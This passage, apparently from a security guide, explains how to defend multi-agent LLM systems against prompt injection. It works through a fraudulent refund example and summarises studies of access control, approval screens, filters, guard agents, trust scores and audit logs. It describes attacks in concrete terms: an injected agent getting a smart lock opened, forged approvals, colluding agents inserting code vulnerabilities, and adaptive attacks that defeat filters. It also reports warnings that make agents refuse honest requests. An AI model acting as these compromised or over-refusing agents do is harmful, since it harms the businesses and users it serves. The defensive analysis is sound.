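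The retailer will still need some way to remove a label. In checked downgrading, ordinary code tests an untrusted value and, if it passes, lets it through as trusted for one purpose. The code can check that order 4471 exists and belongs to the logged-in customer. After that, it hardly matters that the number came from a stranger's message. The code can't check whether the lid was cracked, so the reason should stay untrusted, and the policy has to set how much the retailer will pay on an untrusted reason.

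A format check can miss an attack, because an ID can have the right number of digits and still belong to the attacker, as in the smart home example. A model is also a poor checker, because it would have to read the untrusted text, and an injection there could influence its decision.

### The agent that unlocked the front door

In January 2026, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* proposed SEAgent, a form of mandatory access control for multi-agent systems. Under mandatory access control, a central policy decides what may happen and the agents can't override it. SEAgent labels every agent, tool and database in advance, for example by whether its source is trusted and how sensitive its actions are. While the agents work, it builds a graph of how information has moved between them. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for a forbidden path.

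The researchers built an attack to show why the path matters. A user installs a web browser application that comes from an outside source and includes a search agent. The search agent has hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. It has no access to the lock, but in this system, AIOS-AutoGen, it can broadcast a message to all the other agents, and the smart-lock agent responds by opening the door. The researchers also succeeded with a search agent that had no hidden instructions, by planting the instruction in the content it retrieved.

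With SEAgent running, the search agent is labeled "unfiltered" and the unlocking tool is highly sensitive. One policy denies any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them. SEAgent therefore blocked the call and warned the user. This was a single demonstration, so there is no success rate for either case.

The larger tests used single agents. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time without a defence and never with SEAgent. The attacks in the main results were fixed in advance, not adapted to the defence. An adaptive attacker would gain little by rewording an injection, since SEAgent's policies mostly ignore wording. Looking for a mislabelled tool or a route that the graph doesn't record would work better.

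The evidence on how often SEAgent prevents agents from completing legitimate tasks is weaker. On a benchmark of everyday tool use, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before it tried to save a health record or book an appointment. In a version of the benchmark with longer conversations, the share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29% with SEAgent. The multi-agent test of task completion ran with the labels and policies switched off, so it measured the effect of SEAgent's other components but not of its blocking.

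That omission matters for a company like the retailer. Another of SEAgent's policies denies any path from an unfiltered external source to a tool that makes changes of moderate or high sensitivity. Every refund follows such a path, from the contact form to the payment service. The retailer could set the policy to ask an employee instead, who could then block the action, allow it once or always allow the pattern. An employee who has already approved twenty kettle refunds would be tempted to choose "always allow", but if the exception records only the path and not the amount, it also allows the £900 refund.

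### Containing a compromised reviewer

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (September 2026), Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested a check that depends on the proposed action and not on the steps that led to it. Their chain had a Supervisor, a Researcher that retrieves documents, a Validator that approves or rejects each task, and an Executor that changes a database of emails. The Executor required both a signed approval for the specific task and permission from a separate policy, written in ordinary code, that never reads the retrieved documents.

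They ran 60 tasks (36 legitimate and 24 unsafe) three times under two attacks. In one, which they call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a program that forged approvals and held the signing key. In the other, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a false claim that someone had already approved the task.

| Attack | Defence | Unsafe tasks carried out | Legitimate tasks blocked |
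|---|---|---|---|
| Forging Validator | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Forging Validator | On | 0% | 0% |
| False claim in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| False claim in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% |
| False claim in a document | On, with a model that removes such claims | 0% | 7.4% |

The fall from 100% to 0% follows from the design. The forging Validator approved everything without consulting a model, and the policy initially used the same labels that the researchers used to mark the answers. They then repeated the test with a short list of permitted actions, written without access to the labels, and still no unsafe task went through. But the same team wrote the list and the tasks, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60, so the test doesn't show what happens when a policy is wrong, as a real company's sometimes will be.

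A more informative run tested the signature and the policy separately. Against an attacker who held the signing key, the signature alone gave no protection, while the policy alone protected as well as the two combined. The retailer's equivalent is a payment service that limits each refund to the price of the order, regardless of any approvals attached to the request.

The false claim in a document never led to an unsafe action, even without the defence, so this part of the study can't show that the defence stops such attacks. Unexpectedly, the Validator treated the claim as so suspicious that it rejected 53 of 108 legitimate tasks with the defence on. The rejection rate was higher with the defence off, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and the defence acts only after the Validator has approved a task. An attacker might therefore be able to stop honest customers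 from getting money they are owed, even without being able to take money from the retailer.

The attacks weren't adaptive. Safin and colleagues say that the false claim was conspicuous and that a subtler one might deceive the Validator. The policy would still apply, since it doesn't take the document as input. All the results come from one model and one arrangement of agents.

### What a human approver needs to see

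The retailer will want a person to decide on actions that no fixed rule covers. Approval works only if that person can see what is about to happen. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A supervisor who sees only "Allow the refund agent to use the payment service?" can't judge the request, because the agent uses that service all day.

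When a person has to approve an action, such as a payment, the description on the approval screen must not come from an agent that outside text may have influenced. Such an agent can write a convincing reason for a payment as easily as it can request one. Ordinary code should fill the screen from the payment request itself and from records that the agents can't change.

| What the case agent's ticket says | What the approval screen should show | Where the code gets it |
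|---|---|---|
| A supervisor has approved this | No approval on record | Approvals database |
| Refund £900 on order 4471 | Customer paid £38 | Order database |
| Send it to the customer's card | This card did not pay for the order | Payment request and order database |
| The lid arrived cracked | The customer's message, unedited and marked as his words | Contact form |

A supervisor who saw the right-hand side of the table would need a few seconds to refuse. Her approval must also cover only one exact payment. If she approves £38 to the original card, the payment service should refuse any other amount or card. Otherwise, the agent could change the request after she approves it.

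A valid payment can still be the wrong decision. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a new contract. If the reviewer saw only the supplier and the price, the renewal would look like any other invoice, so the screen must also show which task the agent was working on.

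Each request for approval takes a supervisor's time and attention. If the retailer pays 2,000 refunds a day and a supervisor spends 30 seconds on each, the checks take almost 17 hours a day. If ordinary code handles the 98% that fall within fixed limits, the supervisor can check the remaining 40 in 20 minutes.

Attention is probably the scarcer of the two. If one request in a thousand is fraudulent, a supervisor who approves everything without reading will be right 99.9% of the time, and she may go months without learning that she missed one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Meta lists a user who blindly confirms a warning among the ways its rule can fail. An attacker can make this worse by sending many harmless complaints that need approval before sending the fraudulent one. Employees who find approval requests too disruptive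 may also move their work to tools with fewer controls, according to OpenAI's guide.

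## Filters, guard agents and trust scores

Employees can't read every message between agents, so a company may also use software to flag messages or senders that look dangerous. The retailer could use five such methods against the line about the £900 refund.

| Method | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Mark | Label the support agent's request as text from another agent |
| Warning | Tell the case agent, in its system prompt, to be suspicious of unusual requests |
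| Filter | Score the request for signs of injection before the case agent reads it |
| Guard agent | Review the refund agent's proposed payment and allow or block it |
| Trust score | Reduce the refund agent's permissions if its record gets worse |

All five depend on a judgement about text or conduct, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

### Marking where text came from

Lee and Tiwari, who built the self-copying injection, also proposed a defence called LLM Tagging. The program adds a marker to each agent's response so that the next model can distinguish it from a user's request. Neither tagging nor the older defences they tried stopped the injection from spreading when used alone, but combining tagging with older defences gave strong protection.

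In the retailer's chain this marker would carry little information, because every request to the case agent comes from another agent. A label naming the original source, such as "contains a customer's words", would be more useful. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, tested a closer approach, in which the agent's program labels text with the channel it arrived through (A2A, a tool or memory) before the model reads it. The models recognized malicious content much better with these labels, although the test covered only three agent programs and five models.

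In the six-agent system of *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, signing messages and recording their origin cut the success rate of injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Of the two measures, only the record of origin can help when a genuine agent passes on a stranger's text. Ordinary code should write that record, since a model can drop it as easily as it drops an attribution such as "customer says".

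### Warnings and false memories in a simulated laboratory

A warning is easy to add, but it can make agents refuse legitimate work. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI, measured the effects of such warnings in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Each run began with an ordinary research task. After two messages, the researchers sent one agent a malicious instruction intended to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. They never sent it to the agent in charge of the robot, because that agent would probably have obeyed at once without passing it on.

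One study compared four defences. Two were instructions in the system prompt. The "passive" instructions told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the "active" ones also told them to work against the spread of such messages. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of receiving a malicious message. In the passive version the agent had refused, and in the active version it had also warned the other agents. The memories described attacks unrelated to explosions.

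The researchers tested each defence in 180 runs, 36 on each of five OpenAI models. In a separate experiment, they gave agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
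| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Active vaccines cut the number of runs with an explosion from 42 to 18, and active instructions did almost as well, cutting it to 22. The defences also reduced the number of messages from compromised agents. The largest reduction was 2.8 messages, for GPT-4 Turbo with passive instructions.

The instructions reduced cooperation much more. One version of GPT-4o caused no explosions with either kind of instruction, but the share of harmless requests it accepted fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with passive instructions and to 16.7% with active ones. A case agent that behaved like this would turn away many customers with unusual but honest complaints.

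Some failures also don't show up in the averages. Passive vaccines made no difference to GPT-4o mini, which caused an explosion in half its runs with or without them. Instructions seem to have made GPT-3.5 worse, with explosions rising from 5 in 36 runs to 10 and 12. A company therefore has to test a warning on the model it uses.

Vaccines seemed to reduce cooperation very little in this study, but the evidence is limited. The study measured cooperation only roughly, by whether agents accepted odd requests, and did not measure whether they still finished their work. It used one laboratory, 12 malicious messages and models from 2024 or earlier. Peigné and colleagues also name the simplicity of their attacks as a major limitation.

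### Filters and guard agents

A filter can sit between any two agents. *ChannelGuard* (2026) describes one that checks tool results, memory and messages between agents, then passes, shortens or blocks the text before the next model reads it.

A guard agent usually looks at what another agent is about to do. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of guard agent on teams of coding agents. A monitor judged each action separately, while a guardian also remembered earlier actions. In one test, a single compromised agent tried to slip vulnerabilities into the code. In another, two agents worked together against the rest.

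| Defence | Attack success, one compromised agent | Attack success, two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% |

Only the two drops to 12% were statistically significant. The warning did little here, although a similar warning cut the success rate from 36% to 7% when users asked browser agents to do harmful things. Warnings that work against malicious users may not work when the threat is another agent that has been compromised.

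Neither guard helped against collusion, because each agent's actions could look harmless on their own. The retailer could have the same problem if one task changed a customer's payment card and a later task refunded an order to that card.

The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents usually recovered by trying again, so they completed about as many tasks as before. A stricter alarm threshold removed the false alarms but increased attack success from 12% to 30%. Hagag and colleagues used fixed attacks and acknowledge that this probably makes the defences look better than they are.

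### What happens when attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks designed to defeat them. The defences added prompts, retrained the model, filtered text or relied on a secret that the attacker was not supposed to know. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate was above 90% against three of the four filters and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard.

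Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop users from making a chatbot break its own rules, which is a different problem from prompt injection. The attackers also had large computing budgets and, when attacking the filters, got more feedback than a stranger using a contact form would. The test shows that published success rates against fixed attacks are a poor guide to security, but it doesn't predict how often the retailer's filter would fail.

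*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported lower success rates than the 2025 result, using a more limited attacker. It tested ten defences against an attacker that could revise its text six times and learned only whether it had succeeded. On GPT-4o mini, success against PIGuard rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28.0%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose only to 4.6%. Success therefore increased, as it did in 2025, but the size of the increase depends on the attacker and the model.

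The filters also removed text that agents needed. With PIGuard or another filter, ProtectAI, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by a quarter to a half on every model. The filters were weakest against attacks when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on this list". Attacks succeeded against PIGuard 54.2% of the time on such tasks, and 17.3% of the time when the user had specified everything. Maria's "sort out this complaint" is closer to the kind of task that leaves the choice to outside text.

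Several 2026 results suggest that defences do better when they don't depend on a model recognising an attack:

- In Ma and colleagues' tests, designs that restrict an agent's actions or track where data came from mostly held up, though some of them lost many ordinary tasks.
- *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examined a defence enforced outside the model. Attack success was 4.2% before the attack adapted and 2.6% after, on a very small sample. The paper warns that its contrast with the failures of 2025 is not a controlled comparison.
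- *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups that were meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked replies before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

The last of these is also a filter, so filtering itself is not the weakness. Code can search for a secret the company already knows, but it has no equivalent way to recognise a false claim about a supervisor.

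Models themselves have become harder to attack. In a public competition with 464 participants, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recorded that between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded against each of 13 models. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable automated attackers still succeeded against even the most robust model tested. The researchers had switched off the filters outside the model, so this result applies only to the models themselves.

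### Ten attacks in a million messages

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a large company's agents exchange one million messages a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 9,999.9 | 10,009.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 989,990.1 | 989,990.6 |
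| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The filter raises about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. Reviewing each alarm for 30 seconds would take employees 83 hours a day. If the filter blocked messages automatically, it would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate tasks a day.

In general, if p is the share of messages that are malicious, d the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of harmless messages it flags, the probability that an alarm is real is

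p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%, or one harmless message in 105,000.

A second filter could check only the flagged messages. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about 9 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, and a person could review those. But two filters trained on similar examples will probably make many of the same mistakes.

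Putting a filter at every handover blocks more requests from honest customers. If three independent filters each block 1% of harmless messages, about 3% of honest requests would fail somewhere along the chain. Persistent attackers can still get through. Against one filter with a 95% detection rate, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Trust scores and the agent that waits

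A trust score judges an agent by its record. The obvious weakness is an agent that behaves well until it gains power. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, try to deal with such a "sleeper" by scoring five layers of trust separately. Applied to the refund agent, the layers ask roughly these questions:

- **Epistemic:** are its statements accurate, and is its confidence justified?
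- **Behavioural:** does it cooperate?
- **Role:** does it keep to its job?
- **Social:** can others hold it to account?
- **Institutional:** does it follow the organisation's rules?

Each layer needs a regular check that the agent passes or fails. If a is the weighted number of passes and b the weighted number of failures, trust in that layer is a / (a + b). Old results gradually lose weight, and in the paper's simulation a failure counts three times as much as a pass. An agent that passes 90% of its checks therefore settles at a trust score of 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13.

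A low score in one layer also lowers the scores of layers that depend on it. If the refund agent's statements become unreliable, its friendly behaviour counts for less. The program then combines the five scores into one that stays close to the lowest. With equal weights and the simulation's settings, the combined score can exceed the lowest score by at most about 31%. The agent has a permission only while the combined score and the scores of the layers required for that permission are high enough. The program recalculates the scores at every step and withdraws the permission when one of these falls too far.

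Nipu and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an agent can't keep a high-risk permission by behaving agreeably while a layer on which all the others depend collapses. They then simulated one agent numerically, using random passes and failures rather than a language model and real tasks. At step 80, the agent's epistemic pass rate fell from about 90% to 30%, while its behaviour stayed good. The program withdrew the permission an average of 3.1 steps later.

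That speed may depend largely on the chosen threshold. With the paper's settings, three steps would lower epistemic trust only from 0.75 to about 0.7, so the combined score must already have been close to the threshold. A short run of bad luck might therefore make an honest agent lose its permission too. The paper doesn't report how often such mistakes happen.

The theory rests on three assumptions, which vary in how realistic they are.

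| Assumption | Would it hold at the retailer? |
|---|---|
| Every layer has an informative check | Partly. Code can check an order's price, but not whether a lid was cracked |
| The company knows which layers depend on which | Doubtful. The program takes these links as given and does not learn them |
| The company sets a threshold for each permission | Yes, but it would need data to choose sensible ones |

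A sleeper could also stay accurate, polite and within its role until it makes one harmful payment. None of its scores would fall beforehand, and withdrawing its permission three steps later wouldn't recover the money. Prompt injection causes a similar problem without a sleeper. An honest refund agent with a perfect record can receive the £900 line in its next task, and its past conduct gives little information about that message.

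Trust scores are better suited to gradual failures, such as an agent that becomes less accurate after a model update. They may also help with another company's agent, whose inner workings the retailer can't inspect.

### Why use them as a second layer

These methods are still worth having as a second defense behind firm limits. Nasr and colleagues consider filters limited but useful, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections Google found on the open web were unsophisticated.

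Suppose strangers send 1,000 fraudulent requests, each for £900 on a £38 order, and the retailer pays every request that gets through. The filter stops 95% of ordinary attacks but none from an attacker who has learned to get past it.

| Defence | Loss from ordinary attacks | Loss if the attacker gets past the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | £45,000 | £900,000 |
| Refunds limited to the order's price | £38,000 | £38,000 |
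| Both | £1,900 | £38,000 |

The limit sets the maximum loss, and the filter reduces ordinary losses below it. A filter or guard can also detect patterns that a fixed limit allows, such as forty complaints in one day with nearly the same wording.

To keep the layers in this order, the retailer should use a filter's result to remove permissions but never to add them. A message that passes the filter should face the same payment limits as before. Instead of blocking a flagged message, the retailer could send it through the version of the service with fixed fields and no free text, so that a false alarm would do much less harm.

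*MAS-Guard* (2026) similarly combines fixed rules about agents' roles, connections and permissions with checks that interpret text. Kurakin and colleagues also conclude that companies should not rely only on hardening the model.

A company that uses several layers needs to know which layer stopped an attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack in *AutoDojo* succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter would have looked excellent. Han therefore separates four outcomes: the model refuses, the model starts and then stops, the surrounding program blocks the action, or the attack succeeds. A single attack success rate would combine the first three.

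### Tracing an action back to the text behind it

If the retailer does pay £900 to a stranger, an investigator has to work backwards from the payment to the contact form. A list of tool calls would show that the refund agent paid and that the case agent asked it to, but not what either agent had read.

In Han's test system, a separate program between the agent and its model records every request and response word for word, including any labels of origin. It also records the time and the model's identity. The agent can't suppress or rewrite this record.

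Han finds the records of one attack by time and model, which works in a test. A company that handles thousands of complaints at once also needs identifiers that link each message to the ones behind it. For every call to a model, the retailer's log should contain:

- an identifier for the call, and identifiers for every message, ticket, memory and tool result in its context
- the exact text of that context, with the origin of each part
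- the model's version, its instructions and the time
- the exact output, including any tool call and its inputs
- the credential the agent used, the person or agent it acted for, and the result of each permission check
- the verdict of each filter or guard, and what the system did in response

The investigator could then follow the £900 payment back in five steps.

1. The payment record identifies the refund agent's tool call.
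2. That call's context contains a task from the case agent.
3. The case agent's context contains the support agent's request, which states the supervisor's approval as fact.
4. The support agent's context contains the customer's original message, where the claim first appears.
5. The approvals database has no matching entry, so the claim was false.

The log must keep the version of the ticket that each agent read, since someone may have edited the ticket later. It must also cover shared memory and stored notes, or the audit trail will end at text whose author is unknown.

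Even a complete log shows only which text was present when the model acted, not which part of it caused the action. An agent's explanation of its action is weak evidence, because the same injected text may have influenced the explanation. A better test is to repeat the call many times, with and without the suspicious line, in a copy of the system that can't make payments. If 12 of 20 runs with the line produce a £900 payment request and none of 20 runs without it do, the line very probably caused the payment.

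Full records are also sensitive because they contain customers' messages and sometimes passwords or keys. The retailer should restrict who can read them and delete them after a fixed period. Any agent it uses to search the log will also read the attacker's text, so that agent should have no tools that can change anything or send data out.
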